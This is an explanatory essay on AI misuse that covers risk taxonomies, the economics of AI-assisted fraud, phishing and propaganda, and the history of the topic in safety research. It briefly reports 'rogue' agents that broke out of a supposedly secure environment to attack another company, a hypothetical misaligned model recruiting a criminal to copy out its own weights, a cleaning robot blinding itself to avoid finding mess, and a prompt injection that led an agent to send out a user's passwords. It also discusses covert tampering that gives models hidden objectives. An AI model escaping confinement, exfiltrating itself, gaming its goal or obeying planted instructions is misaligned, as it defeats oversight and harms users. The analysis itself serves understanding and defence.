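# Misuse of AI: how it amplifies existing dangers, and why it is so widely discussed

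## What counts as misuse of AI, and how does it differ from other AI risks?

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an artificial intelligence system to cause harm. Suppose a scammer who poses as a bank employee has a chatbot write his messages to the bank's customers. The chatbot works as its makers intended, and the harmful aim comes from the scammer. Most misuse similarly uses AI for an old purpose, and its main fields (computer crime, fraud, propaganda, surveillance and weapons) all existed before AI.

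The chatbot is an example of general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and analysing images. A narrow system does one thing, such as playing chess. Because general-purpose AI is so versatile, the same chatbot that helps the fraudster may also help the bank's staff draft warnings to customers. Technology that can be used for both harmless and harmful purposes is called dual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that systems that write working code also help people create malicious software. Many newer systems are AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent could write the fraudster's messages, send them and answer the replies.

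A safeguard is a measure that makes misuse harder. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research institute GovAI, covers five practices: filtering the data a model learns from, training it further after that first stage, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and testing before release. Several of these work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after its release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no developer is watching.

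Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with AI than with the other tools open to them, such as a search engine. What they could do without AI is called the baseline. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report in which the company describes misuse it found on its own services, looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. An operation can improve in these ways without doing more harm. A fraudster who uses AI to send 400 messages a day instead of 20 has increased his output twentyfold, but he steals no more than before if the bank stops every extra transfer.

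The answer can also depend on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk, which is closely related to uplift, as the increase over the risk that existing models or other technologies already pose. By that measure, a new chatbot may add almost no risk because last year's chatbot already wrote good messages.

### Two ways of sorting AI risks

Misuse is one of three categories of AI risk that Bengio and colleagues use. They usually call it malicious use, and it includes criminal content such as scams and fake intimate images, the manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, from invented facts to a loss of control that people have no clear way to reverse. Systemic risks, such as lost jobs and weakened human judgement, come from the spread of AI through society and the economy.

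*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind, an AI developer, approaches harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. It sorts risks into four areas according to which actor, if any, has bad intent. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| What drives the harm | Bengio and colleagues | Shah and colleagues | Example |
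|---|---|---|---|
| A person who intends it | Malicious use | Misuse | A hacker attacks critical infrastructure with AI help |
| An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Malfunctions | Misalignment | An AI gives convincing answers that it "knows" to be wrong |
| An AI system that does not know its output will do harm | Malfunctions | Mistakes | An agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance |
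| Incentives and interactions among many actors | Systemic risks | Structural risks | AI takes over more and more political and economic decisions |

Misalignment usually means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Shah and colleagues add that the system must "know" this, but they use the word broadly. It covers any cause of the bad output that lies in the system or its training, including a learned bias that the system cannot put into words. A mistake has a cause outside the system, in a fact about the world that the system lacked. Structural risk, an idea that Zwetsloot and Dafoe put forward in 2019, is harm that arises from competition and incentives among many actors, with no single wrongdoer or fault.

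European regulation uses the term "systemic risks" for some dangers that Bengio and colleagues classify as malicious use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the code of practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, and the code's list of systemic risks includes help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

Neither team claims that its categories never overlap. Shah and colleagues say that theirs is "not a categorization", and they offer a mixed case in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it copy its own parameters out of the company. They sort risks to guide the choice of remedies, and the sorting works fairly well for that purpose, as two recent sets of break-ins show. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a case in which a group, most likely one with Chinese state backing, used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models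 for espionage. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, report on "rogue" agents at OpenAI that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 from a supposedly secure internal environment. The developer can close the culprits' accounts in the espionage case, but closing a customer's account would have achieved nothing in the OpenAI case, because the fault lies with the agents and the arrangements for confining them. The OpenAI case is therefore a malfunction under Bengio and colleagues' scheme, and misalignment or a mistake under Shah and colleagues', depending on what the agents "knew".

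What causes the harm also affects what a test can establish. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, because nobody is trying to make the precautions fail. A misuser is trying to make them fail, and may put in far more effort than the company's own testers. Shah and colleagues also argue that testers can in principle find misalignment by examining the model alone, whereas misuse depends on the setting. For example, a request to find the weak points in a piece of software looks the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief.

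### Why an obedient AI can still be misused

Making AI do as it is told does not remove the risk of misuse. The fraudster's chatbot did what its user asked, and a more obedient one would have served him better. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that human misuse "may begin with a system working exactly as intended".

In a 2023 paper, Friederich applied this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. An AGI perfectly aligned with its operators tries, by definition, to do whatever they want, so it will help them dominate other people if they want to. Work on alignment might then reduce the danger of an AGI acting against its operators' wishes but increase the danger of operators misusing it.

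Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that the argument depends on the alignment target, meaning the group whose aims the system is to follow. Friederich's conclusion holds if the target is a single user, but not if the target is broad enough to include the people that user would harm. The definition of alignment therefore cannot by itself show that alignment makes misuse more likely. They do not treat this as a full answer, because alignment probably comes in degrees, and if imperfect alignment failed to prevent even one misuse of a very powerful system, the result could be catastrophic.

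The reply seems logically right to me, but an AI that follows a broad target is no longer simply obedient, and somebody has to choose the target. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) describes alignment methods as tools without a purpose of their own. The techniques that now keep models from producing hate speech would serve a censor equally well, and whoever defines the values decides how the techniques are used. A broad target can therefore stop the fraudster, but it doesn't protect against the people who set it.

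### Cases that fit badly

Suppose a government uses AI to follow the posts and movements of its critics, and its own laws allow this. If misuse means deliberate harm, this could still count as misuse, as the critics will say, though officials will defend it as keeping public order. The definition that Bengio and colleagues give is broad enough to include the case, but surveillance is not among their four topics under malicious use, and they dropped privacy, a subject of their 2025 edition, when they narrowed the scope in 2026. Shah and colleagues mention surveillance and entrenched dictatorship among structural risks, which they describe as harms that nobody intends. That category fits poorly, since a government that tracks its critics intends to track them. Their definition of misuse would cover the case only if the developer objected, because it requires that the user act "against the intent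 of the developer". Anthropic, by contrast, lists surveillance as one of seven harm areas in its threat report, including systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents.

In 2026, a developer objected to a requested use of its AI rather than a proven abuse. According to Euronews' *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026), the Pentagon asked in January for unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Anthropic went to court, and a judge put Trump's order on hold. The government argued that contracted suppliers cannot set terms on how their products are used. If the definition of misuse depends on the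 developer's intent, disputes like this one are about what counts as misuse.

Shah and colleagues' four areas of risk do not cover a developer that deliberately uses its own model to cause harm. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to steer voters quietly towards the candidate its owner prefers. This is not misuse on their definition, because the developer wants it. It is not misalignment or a mistake, because the system does what the developer intended, and it is not structural, because there is a wrongdoer. Shah and colleagues never claimed to cover everything, and a company planning its own precautions will naturally think first of outsiders, but this is still a gap. Bengio and colleagues do count the case as misuse, since for them anyone can be the malicious actor. They also discuss tampering, in which someone secretly interferes with a model's development to give it hidden objectives,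 and they report a worry that an individual or small group could gain covert influence this way. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that tampering would work in practice.

A careless user can cause real harm without intending it, and neither Shah and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues would class this as misuse. For example, an office manager might tell an AI agent to delete "old" customer files, and the agent might delete records that the firm is legally required to keep. Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake, because the user did not ask for or intend the harmful result and the agent did not know of the legal duty. The case is less clear under Bengio and colleagues' scheme. They define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, but the agent arguably did what it was told. If the manager had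 instead relied on false legal advice from a chatbot, the case would be easier to classify, because Bengio and colleagues count false output as a malfunction and list excessive trust in it among their systemic risks.

The last awkward case is an outsider who hijacks someone else's agent. Gardhouse and colleagues divide the misuse of agents into deploying one's own agent for harm and taking over another person's. As an example of the second, they cite an attack in which hidden instructions on a website led Google's Antigravity agent to collect a user's passwords and code and send them out. Bengio and colleagues cover such attacks in their section on cyberattacks, and so treat them as malicious use. Shah and colleagues' definition fits less neatly, because it refers to a "user" who intends harm, and here the user is the victim. But they liken their definition to one from 2018 that explicitly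 includes compromising an AI system, and on that reading the hijacker counts as a misuser. However the case is classified, checking the account holder would turn up only an innocent customer, so protection has to come from the agent's resistance to planted instructions and from limits on what it can access.

### What it means to amplify an existing risk

AI amplifies a risk when it provides uplift, meaning that it adds to a harm people could already do by other means. Showing this requires knowing what would have happened without the AI, which is seldom easy. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that AI had mainly sped up or scaled existing methods of cyberattack and had not created new kinds. They could not tell how much AI had increased the number of attacks, because better detection might also raise the count.

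The main fields of misuse all involve dangers older than AI. In computer crime, people have long searched software for flaws and written malicious code, and AI can now do part of both jobs. Fraudsters have long impersonated people over the phone, and a cloned voice lets them sound like the victim's own relative or employer. Propagandists have always had to pay or persuade people to write for them, but AI can produce text that, in experiments, can change beliefs as well as human writing does. Surveillance has long depended on people to read files and watch cameras, and AI can take over much of that work. Biological and chemical weapons are far older than chatbots, but in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

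## How does general-purpose AI make harmful activity cheaper?

Fraud and propaganda take skill and working hours, and AI can supply some of both. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) attributes this saving to two common properties of AI systems. A system is "efficient" if, once trained, it can do a task more quickly or cheaply than a person. It is "scalable" if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. A typical face recognition system is both, because it can watch many cameras for much less than human analysts would cost.

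They predicted from these properties that AI would change threats in three ways. It would expand existing threats, since more people could carry out a given attack, more often and against targets that had not been worth the effort. It would introduce new threats, such as drone swarms too large for any human team to steer, or attacks on weaknesses in AI systems themselves. It would also make the typical attack more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace.

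Expansion of existing threats fits most of what Anthropic has found on its own services. In a 2026 analysis, it compared 13,873 observations of malicious activity with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques, and every one fitted an existing category. Analysts who sort cases by an existing catalogue tend to find matches, so this is only modest evidence against new threats. The catalogue also had no entry for attacks that an AI directs without human intervention, and this behaviour distinguished the most dangerous actors.

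### Where the savings come from

One way AI makes harmful activity cheaper is by supplying expertise on demand. A would-be hacker who could not program once had to learn, hire someone or buy a finished tool, but can now ask a model. Shah and colleagues expect this to increase the number of people who can do severe harm. In a threat report covered by CyberScoop in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-backed hackers over lone criminals. It based this on the misuse it caught, which may not be typical.

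AI also replaces routine labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of romance scams, many of them trafficking victims whom gangs had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. Junior workers contact strangers and build trust over weeks, largely by following scripts. Senior staff then talk those strangers into fake investments. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the scripted work.

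To see whether AI could do that work, the team had 22 volunteers chat for a week with two partners, one a human operator and the other an AI agent. The volunteers believed both were human. They complied with 46% of the agent's requests and 18% of the operator's, and they trusted the agent more. The sample is small, and the test covered building trust but not the theft that follows.

Cheap labour lets an attacker pursue more targets at once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) describes how criminals have traditionally had to choose between studying one rich victim closely and sending the same crude attack to millions. Ordinary people have been protected from tailored attacks because they weren't worth a criminal's time. Obscure software has been protected for a similar reason. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users costs less than breaking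 into one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have preferred the popular program. If AI can find simple flaws cheaply, the obscure program becomes worth attacking too.

AI also speeds up the work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) studied spear phishing, in which a fraudster sends a deceptive message tailored to its recipient. They took about 34 minutes to research a person and write the email by hand. Their automated tool did both for roughly four cents, with no human work on the individual message.

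Fraudsters used to need skilled staff to translate messages and tailor them to each victim. Brundage and colleagues foresaw that a fraudster might no longer need to speak the victim's language, and Gressel and colleagues found scam compounds building AI translation systems. Heiding and colleagues' tool gathered accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets. Tailoring also seems to make messages more convincing. In the same study, about 40% of the people who received AI-written emails said the personal details made them trust the message, compared with about 20% for emails by human experts and none for ordinary spam.

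AI can also lower the risk of getting caught. A gang that replaces workers with software has fewer potential witnesses and less need for a building that police can raid. Its messages may also look innocent. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three popular content filters, which flagged none of them, probably because friendly chat is harmless in itself. Brundage and colleagues add that automation lets attackers avoid seeing their victims, which might make some people more willing to attack. Shah and colleagues are less sure about the overall effect on detection, because AI can help investigators too.

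Shah and colleagues approach the subject from the side of the institutions, such as police forces and laws, that normally make serious harm difficult or unattractive. They list four ways in which AI could weaken these protections:

- It increases the possibility of causing harm, by giving its users expertise and a large workforce.
- It decreases detectability.
- It disrupts defences, because laws, norms and monitoring take time to adapt to a new technology.
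- It automates harm at scale, so that a bad actor depends less on other people. One person can use a car as a weapon today, and might be able to use a whole fleet in the future.

Disrupting defences raises the return on an attack until defenders catch up, even though it doesn't lower the attacker's own costs. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of online platforms, which find known images of child abuse by matching digital fingerprints. This works because a fairly limited set of images has circulated repeatedly. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, so matching cannot detect it.

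Their study is based on six-hour workshops with 43 trust and safety experts, who work against online harms such as scams, harassment and extremism. Participants in all five fields studied thought that AI was increasing the scale and speed of attacks and lowering the barrier to entry. They also expected AI to help defenders investigate cases and detect harmful content, but only after a period in which attacks outpaced existing defences. These are informed opinions, and the workshops did not measure costs.

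### When an attempt pays

A simple model shows how these savings affect a criminal who wants money. An attempt pays when

p × V > F/n + m

where p is the chance of success with each target, V is the gain from a success, F is the fixed cost of setting up, n is the number of targets and m is the cost per target. The left side is the average gain per target, and the right side is the average cost.

A hypothetical fraud that succeeds with one target in a thousand and brings in $2,000 each time has an expected gain of $2 per target. If the fraudster pays a writer $4 per target, he loses $2 on each, however many people he contacts. If AI does the writing for $0.05 per target, he makes $1.95 on each before fixed costs. With a set-up cost of $10,000, he breaks even after about 5,100 targets.

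Now suppose that better spam filters and warier customers push p down.

| Chance of success (p) | Expected gain per target | Result at $4 per target | Result at $0.05 per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.00 | −$2.00 | +$1.95 |
| 0.01% | $0.20 | −$3.80 | +$0.15 |
| 0.002% | $0.04 | −$3.96 | −$0.01 |

In the middle row, the defences stop nine in ten of the frauds that used to succeed. The AI-assisted fraud is still profitable, but the fraudster now needs about 67,000 targets to recover his set-up cost. In the bottom row, no number of targets is enough. The fraud loses money at any scale when p falls below m/V, which is 0.2% with human labour and 0.0025% with AI. Because AI makes each attempt 80 times cheaper, defenders have to push the success rate 80 times lower than they would against human labour to make the fraud unprofitable. They can also lower V, for example when a bank delays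 suspicious transfers, or raise m, for example when a company keeps closing the fraudster's accounts.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that even low success rates can be profitable because AI agents can attempt attacks on a massive scale. More attempts spread the fixed cost but don't lower the cost of each additional attempt, so the argument also depends on the price of running models, which the paper expects to keep falling. That price has dropped quickly. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) compares two OpenAI reasoning models released months apart. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $60 with the older model in January 2025 and $8 with the newer one five months later. The cost of a whole attack may not fall as fast, because newer systems may use more tokens.

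Carlini and colleagues use a similar model, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. They point out that mistakes matter little to such an attacker. If 10% of attempts fail because the AI reported a flaw that does not exist, the attacker loses about 10% of the value.

Defenders often have to check what an AI tells them. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) models the costs and benefits of AI for security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders, and includes the time staff spend checking the AI's output. At current prices, adopting AI was unprofitable in most of the simulated set-ups. Profitability depended mainly on how much the AI could do on its own, provided it was accurate enough to trust. Cheaper AI may therefore help attackers sooner than defenders if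 the attackers don't need to check its output. But some do, including propagandists whose campaign could fail if their posts are clumsy.

### What the published estimates show

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) examines how AI could change the cost of influence operations, which try to sway opinion covertly, often through fake accounts. From press reports on Russian operations, Musser estimated that writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, for an average cost of $0.44 a post. In the main scenario, an AI drafts each post and a person approves or rejects it. Reviewing is faster than writing, but Musser could only guess that it was 2 to 10 times faster, and so ran the cost model with 10,000 random combinations of values.

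On average, AI started to save money once about 25% of its drafts were usable. If 75% were usable, the cost of writing fell by more than 67%, which saved over $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts. Several governments had already run campaigns of that size on Twitter.

Musser also calculated that a propagandist would recover a fixed cost of $100,000 after about 233,000 posts if the AI posted without human review, because each post would cost about one cent instead of 44. If the AI company monitored its model, caught one output in ten and shut the account each time, human writers would be cheaper. But if the propagandist could switch to an open-weight model that performs 90% as well, even the best monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts.

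These estimates come from a cost model and cover only the writing. Musser notes that running a network of fake accounts may cost more than writing the posts. Some of the largest campaigns also relied on simple automation, such as accounts that posted verses from the Quran. AI would improve such posts without making them much cheaper.

In an experiment, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and sent each one a deceptive email of one of four kinds. The share who clicked the link was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference between AI and experts. The AI emails were also tailored to each person, while the experts wrote one email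 for their whole group.

Heiding and colleagues' economic estimate fits the break-even formula. A click earns money only if the victim then falls for the rest of the scam. They lacked crime data on how often this happens, so they used the median rate at which ordinary online marketing turns clicks into sales, 2.35%. Multiplying this by a click rate of 53.8% gives p = 1.26%. With a gain of $136 per victim, an industry estimate, each email brings in about $1.72. The automated email costs $0.05 plus a minute of the fraudster's time, worth $0.09 at Russian wages. The expert's email brings in almost the same amount but takes half an hour, worth $2.74, so it loses about a dollar. AI made the fraud profitable by lowering m, the cost of each email, while p stayed almost the same.

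Heiding and colleagues put the fixed cost of building the tool at $16,120, or 260 hours of an engineer's time, which the fraudster recovers after 10,213 targets. That number falls to 2,859 if 7.9% of clicks lead to a payment and rises to 54,123 if only 0.6% do. The estimate that AI could raise profits by up to 50 times for large audiences depends on this uncertain payment rate. They also left out the work of turning a click into money, and they acknowledge that their profit figures are probably too high as a result.

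Comparing AI only with human labour can exaggerate how much it lowers costs, because ordinary software is sometimes cheaper than AI. Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets, as a thief with a stolen archive might. An AI model found about twice as many passwords as older software, with fewer false alarms, but it cost between $60 and $100, compared with $1.50 for the software.

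*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a research prototype of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. One complete run used about $0.70 worth of AI output. The paper argues that prices this low would make small victims worth extorting. Gangs have favoured prominent victims, and average payouts have exceeded $2 million. The $0.70 pays only for the AI model, though, and a real gang would also have to collect and launder the ransom.

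Organisations hire penetration testers to break into their systems and find weaknesses before criminals do. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of ten of these professionals and several AI agents on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. One version of the team's own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. ARTEMIS could pursue several leads at once, but it raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with programs that require clicking through windows.

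Costs may fall further. *PentestChain* (2026) cites an earlier agent that cost $3.52 per attack on a known flaw, about 2.8 times less than human labour, and aims to cut the cost to zero with free and locally run models.

### Why digital harms change first

Most of these estimates cover one part of a longer job. If AI speeds up only that part, the rest becomes the bottleneck. Let a be the share of the work that AI helps with and s how many times faster that share goes. Then

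speed-up = 1/((1 − a) + a/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a job takes 100 hours and AI does its share ten times faster (s = 10). If AI helps with half the work (a = 50%), the job takes 55 hours, 50 of them unaided, and goes 1.8 times faster. If AI helps with 95%, the job takes 14.5 hours and goes 6.9 times faster. A better model does little for the half-aided job, because even an infinitely fast AI could at most double its speed. Giving the AI more of the steps helps far more. This is one reason agents matter for misuse, and it fits Anthropic's finding that the speed and scale of the riskiest operations depended on how much the AI did by itself.

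Purely digital harms are changing first because AI can help with nearly every step. A phishing campaign consists of finding people, reading about them, writing to them and recording who clicks, and Heiding and colleagues automated all of it. A weapon also needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. If, hypothetically, planning and reading made up 30% of such a project and AI did them ten times faster, the whole project would go only about 1.4 times faster. Trials in biology laboratories have tested how much AI advice helps with the practical work. Shah and colleagues similarly argue that if only one of a model's abilities suddenly improves, others will probably become bottlenecks in real tasks and limit the risk.

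Digital harms have bottlenecks too. If AI did the work of the 87% of scam staff who follow scripts, and did it ten times faster, the whole operation would run only about 4.6 times faster, because the other 13%, including the people who collect and launder victims' money, would still work at the same speed. This estimate is rough because it uses each group's share of the staff to approximate its share of the work.

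In political persuasion, the bottleneck is getting people to listen. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used two survey experiments and simulations of a real campaign to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching them. The estimate was $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. But traditional campaigning was much easier to scale up at the time. According to the paper, the risk will probably grow as more people use chatbots.

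### Help to novices and help to experts

The bottleneck formula assumes that the person could have finished the job without AI. That is often true of an expert, who can use AI to save time or make more attempts. A novice may be stuck on a step they could not complete however much time they had. AI lets the novice succeed only if it covers every step they cannot do themselves. A beginner with a perfect written plan still fails if they cannot carry out the practical work. When AI does cover every missing step, it adds a new attacker rather than helping an existing one do more.

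Most of the cost estimates concern capable groups. Musser modelled established propaganda outfits, and Heiding and colleagues budgeted 260 hours of a skilled engineer's time. Carlini and colleagues explicitly assumed a competent criminal gang. The scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied are also large organisations, and AI would help them mainly by replacing junior workers. These studies don't show that a beginner could do the same.

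The evidence on novices is different. The experts Kelley and colleagues consulted believed the barrier to entry was falling, and Anthropic saw lone criminals matching the skill of state hackers. The developers' tests on biological weapons that Bengio and colleagues describe could not rule out that AI models helped novices, but that does not prove that they did. The strongest evidence would come from trials that give some novices an AI model and others only a search engine.

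AI has quickly become more useful to experts, at least in computer intrusion. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought AI was unlikely to help well-resourced state hackers much, because it was worse than skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. By December, Lin and colleagues had an agent that outperformed nine of ten professionals. In 2026, Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model as approaching the most skilled human researchers at this work.

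These results do not measure how much better an expert becomes with AI, since Lin and colleagues tested people and agents separately. Heiding and colleagues combined the two, but having a person check the AI's emails raised the click rate by only two percentage points, a difference too small to mean much in a sample of that size. For that task, the expert benefited mainly from being able to leave the work to the AI.

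## How did misuse enter the AI safety literature?

Long before AI could help anyone commit fraud, some writers worried that new technology would let small groups cause mass harm. Early AI safety researchers worried instead that machines would do harm nobody intended, and for years they left deliberate misuse largely to others.

### Mass harm by small groups

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) compared the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the 20th century with three newer technologies: genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required a large programme. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, feared that the newer technologies would require only knowledge, which would bring "knowledge-enabled mass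 destruction" within reach of individuals. Self-replication would make the damage worse, because an engineered organism can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He proposed that humanity give up some lines of research.

Joy's example of a deliberate killer was a molecular biologist in a Frank Herbert novel who releases a plague to avenge his family. His essay treats intelligent robots mostly as a species that might replace people, not as a weapon. The Register (2000) called the essay a landmark but complained that sensationalists had seized on a quotation about human control of machines from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber.

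Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed, in rough order of probability, the sudden disasters that could wipe out humanity. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, because a nanotechnology weapon seemed easier to build than a defence against it and would need no rare isotopes or large factory. AI came fourth, as "badly programmed superintelligence". The makers of a machine far more intelligent than people might give it a destructive goal by mistake. For example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem might turn the solar system into a calculating device. In one short passage, Bostrom also considered that a small group controlling the first superintelligence could choose its goals and impose the group's values on the world, which would now count as misuse of AI.

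The astronomer Martin Rees brought the worry to a wider audience in *Our Final Century* (2003), which gave civilisation about an even chance of surviving to 2100. Rees also feared biology most, and bet that by 2020 a single case of bioterror or "bioerror" would kill a million people.

Bostrom gave the argument a more general form in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He pictured inventions as balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagined a world where nuclear weapons were easy to make from common materials. Police cannot watch everyone, states often fail to act together, and a few people out of billions want mass destruction, so somebody would eventually use such a weapon.

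A simple formula shows why the number of capable people matters. If N people have the means, and each has an independent probability q of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose each person with the means to carry out an attack has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The yearly chance of at least one attack is about 0.1% if a thousand people have the means, and 63% if a million do. Wider access can therefore make an unlikely attack likely, even if people become no more malicious.

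AI appears in Bostrom's 2019 paper mainly as part of a possible remedy. He discussed near-total surveillance, in which everyone wears a recording device and AI scans the recordings for signs of an attack. He acknowledged that a government could abuse such a system.

### AI safety as accident prevention

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), one of the most influential early research agendas for AI safety, explicitly set misuse aside. It covered only accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" to mean just this.

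"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, none of which involves anyone who means harm. The robot might knock over a vase because it was told only to clean up the mess, or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. The other problems are how to supervise the robot when checking its work takes a lot of time, how to let it experiment safely, and how to keep it reliable in unfamiliar surroundings.

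"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions misuse near the end, in a list of related topics, under the heading "Abuse". The entry consists of one question, how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack or harm others, and one reference, a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. Fairness and security have six references each. A footnote distinguishes security, which concerns attacks against a legitimate AI system, such as fooling a face recognition system, from abuse, which concerns attacks by a system that an adversary controls. Amodei and colleagues called research on all these topics urgent, so they were treating misuse as a separate area of work rather than dismissing it.

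A month earlier, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) had complained in *Unethical Research* that researchers had published hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine but, as far as they knew, none on machines deliberately made malevolent. They argued that computer security benefits from publishing attacks as well as defences. They listed 11 kinds of people and organisations that might want a malevolent AI, including armies, would-be monopolists, doomsday cults and unethical safety researchers hoping to protect their funding. They said they were withholding details that would help a wrongdoer.

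Pistono and Yampolskiy were still thinking mostly of a superhuman AI that would carry out its own plans against humanity, and they paid little attention to ordinary criminals with cheap software. But they anticipated today's dispute over open-weight models. They thought secret, proprietary development would suit a malicious builder, yet conceded that open code might let people with little skill turn a safe system into a dangerous one.

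The complaint did not change the field's priorities much at first. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) cites the two and discusses deliberate abuse, but describes ethical behaviour by the AI itself as its "primary concern".

### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, was the first comprehensive treatment of the subject. It grew out of a two-day workshop held in Oxford a year earlier with experts on AI safety, drones, computer security, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions and included Yampolskiy, as well as Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*. Even so, Brundage and colleagues described AI safety as an "adjacent" area of research that dealt with unintended harm.

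They considered only technologies that existed, at least as research demonstrations, or seemed plausible within five years. They also left out indirect harms, such as mass unemployment, and the danger that competing developers would neglect safety. They sorted the remaining threats into three overlapping domains:

- **Digital security** covers hacking, phishing and attacks on AI systems themselves.
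- **Physical security** covers attacks with drones, robots and autonomous vehicles. In one fictional scenario, an assassin uses a cleaning robot to kill a finance minister.
- **Political security** covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. In another scenario, police detain a man because a predictive system has flagged his angry posts and his plans for a protest.

The report relied on scenarios because Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only of experiments by security researchers. They added that such an attack might be hard to distinguish from one carried out by people or simple automation. In a survey they cited, 62% of attendees at a security conference expected AI-based attacks within a year.

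*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four modest recommendations. It recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that AI researchers take dual use seriously and warn the people who would be affected by any harm they foresee. It also recommended that the field borrow methods such as red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses, from areas with more experience of dual use. The fourth recommendation was to include more kinds of people in the discussion, from civil society to national security.

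The more contentious ideas from Brundage and colleagues were in their research agenda. AI researchers normally published their methods and often their code, but Brundage and colleagues asked whether some results should go through a risk assessment first, and whether companies could offer an AI capability as a service without handing over the system behind it. They raised these as questions, and stressed the benefits of openness and the danger that companies would cite misuse to protect commercial secrets.

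They left open whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. They expected governments and large companies to defend themselves first, leaving individuals, small firms and poorer states more exposed. They also thought it would be harder to protect people from manipulation than computers from hacking. They acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves on many points.

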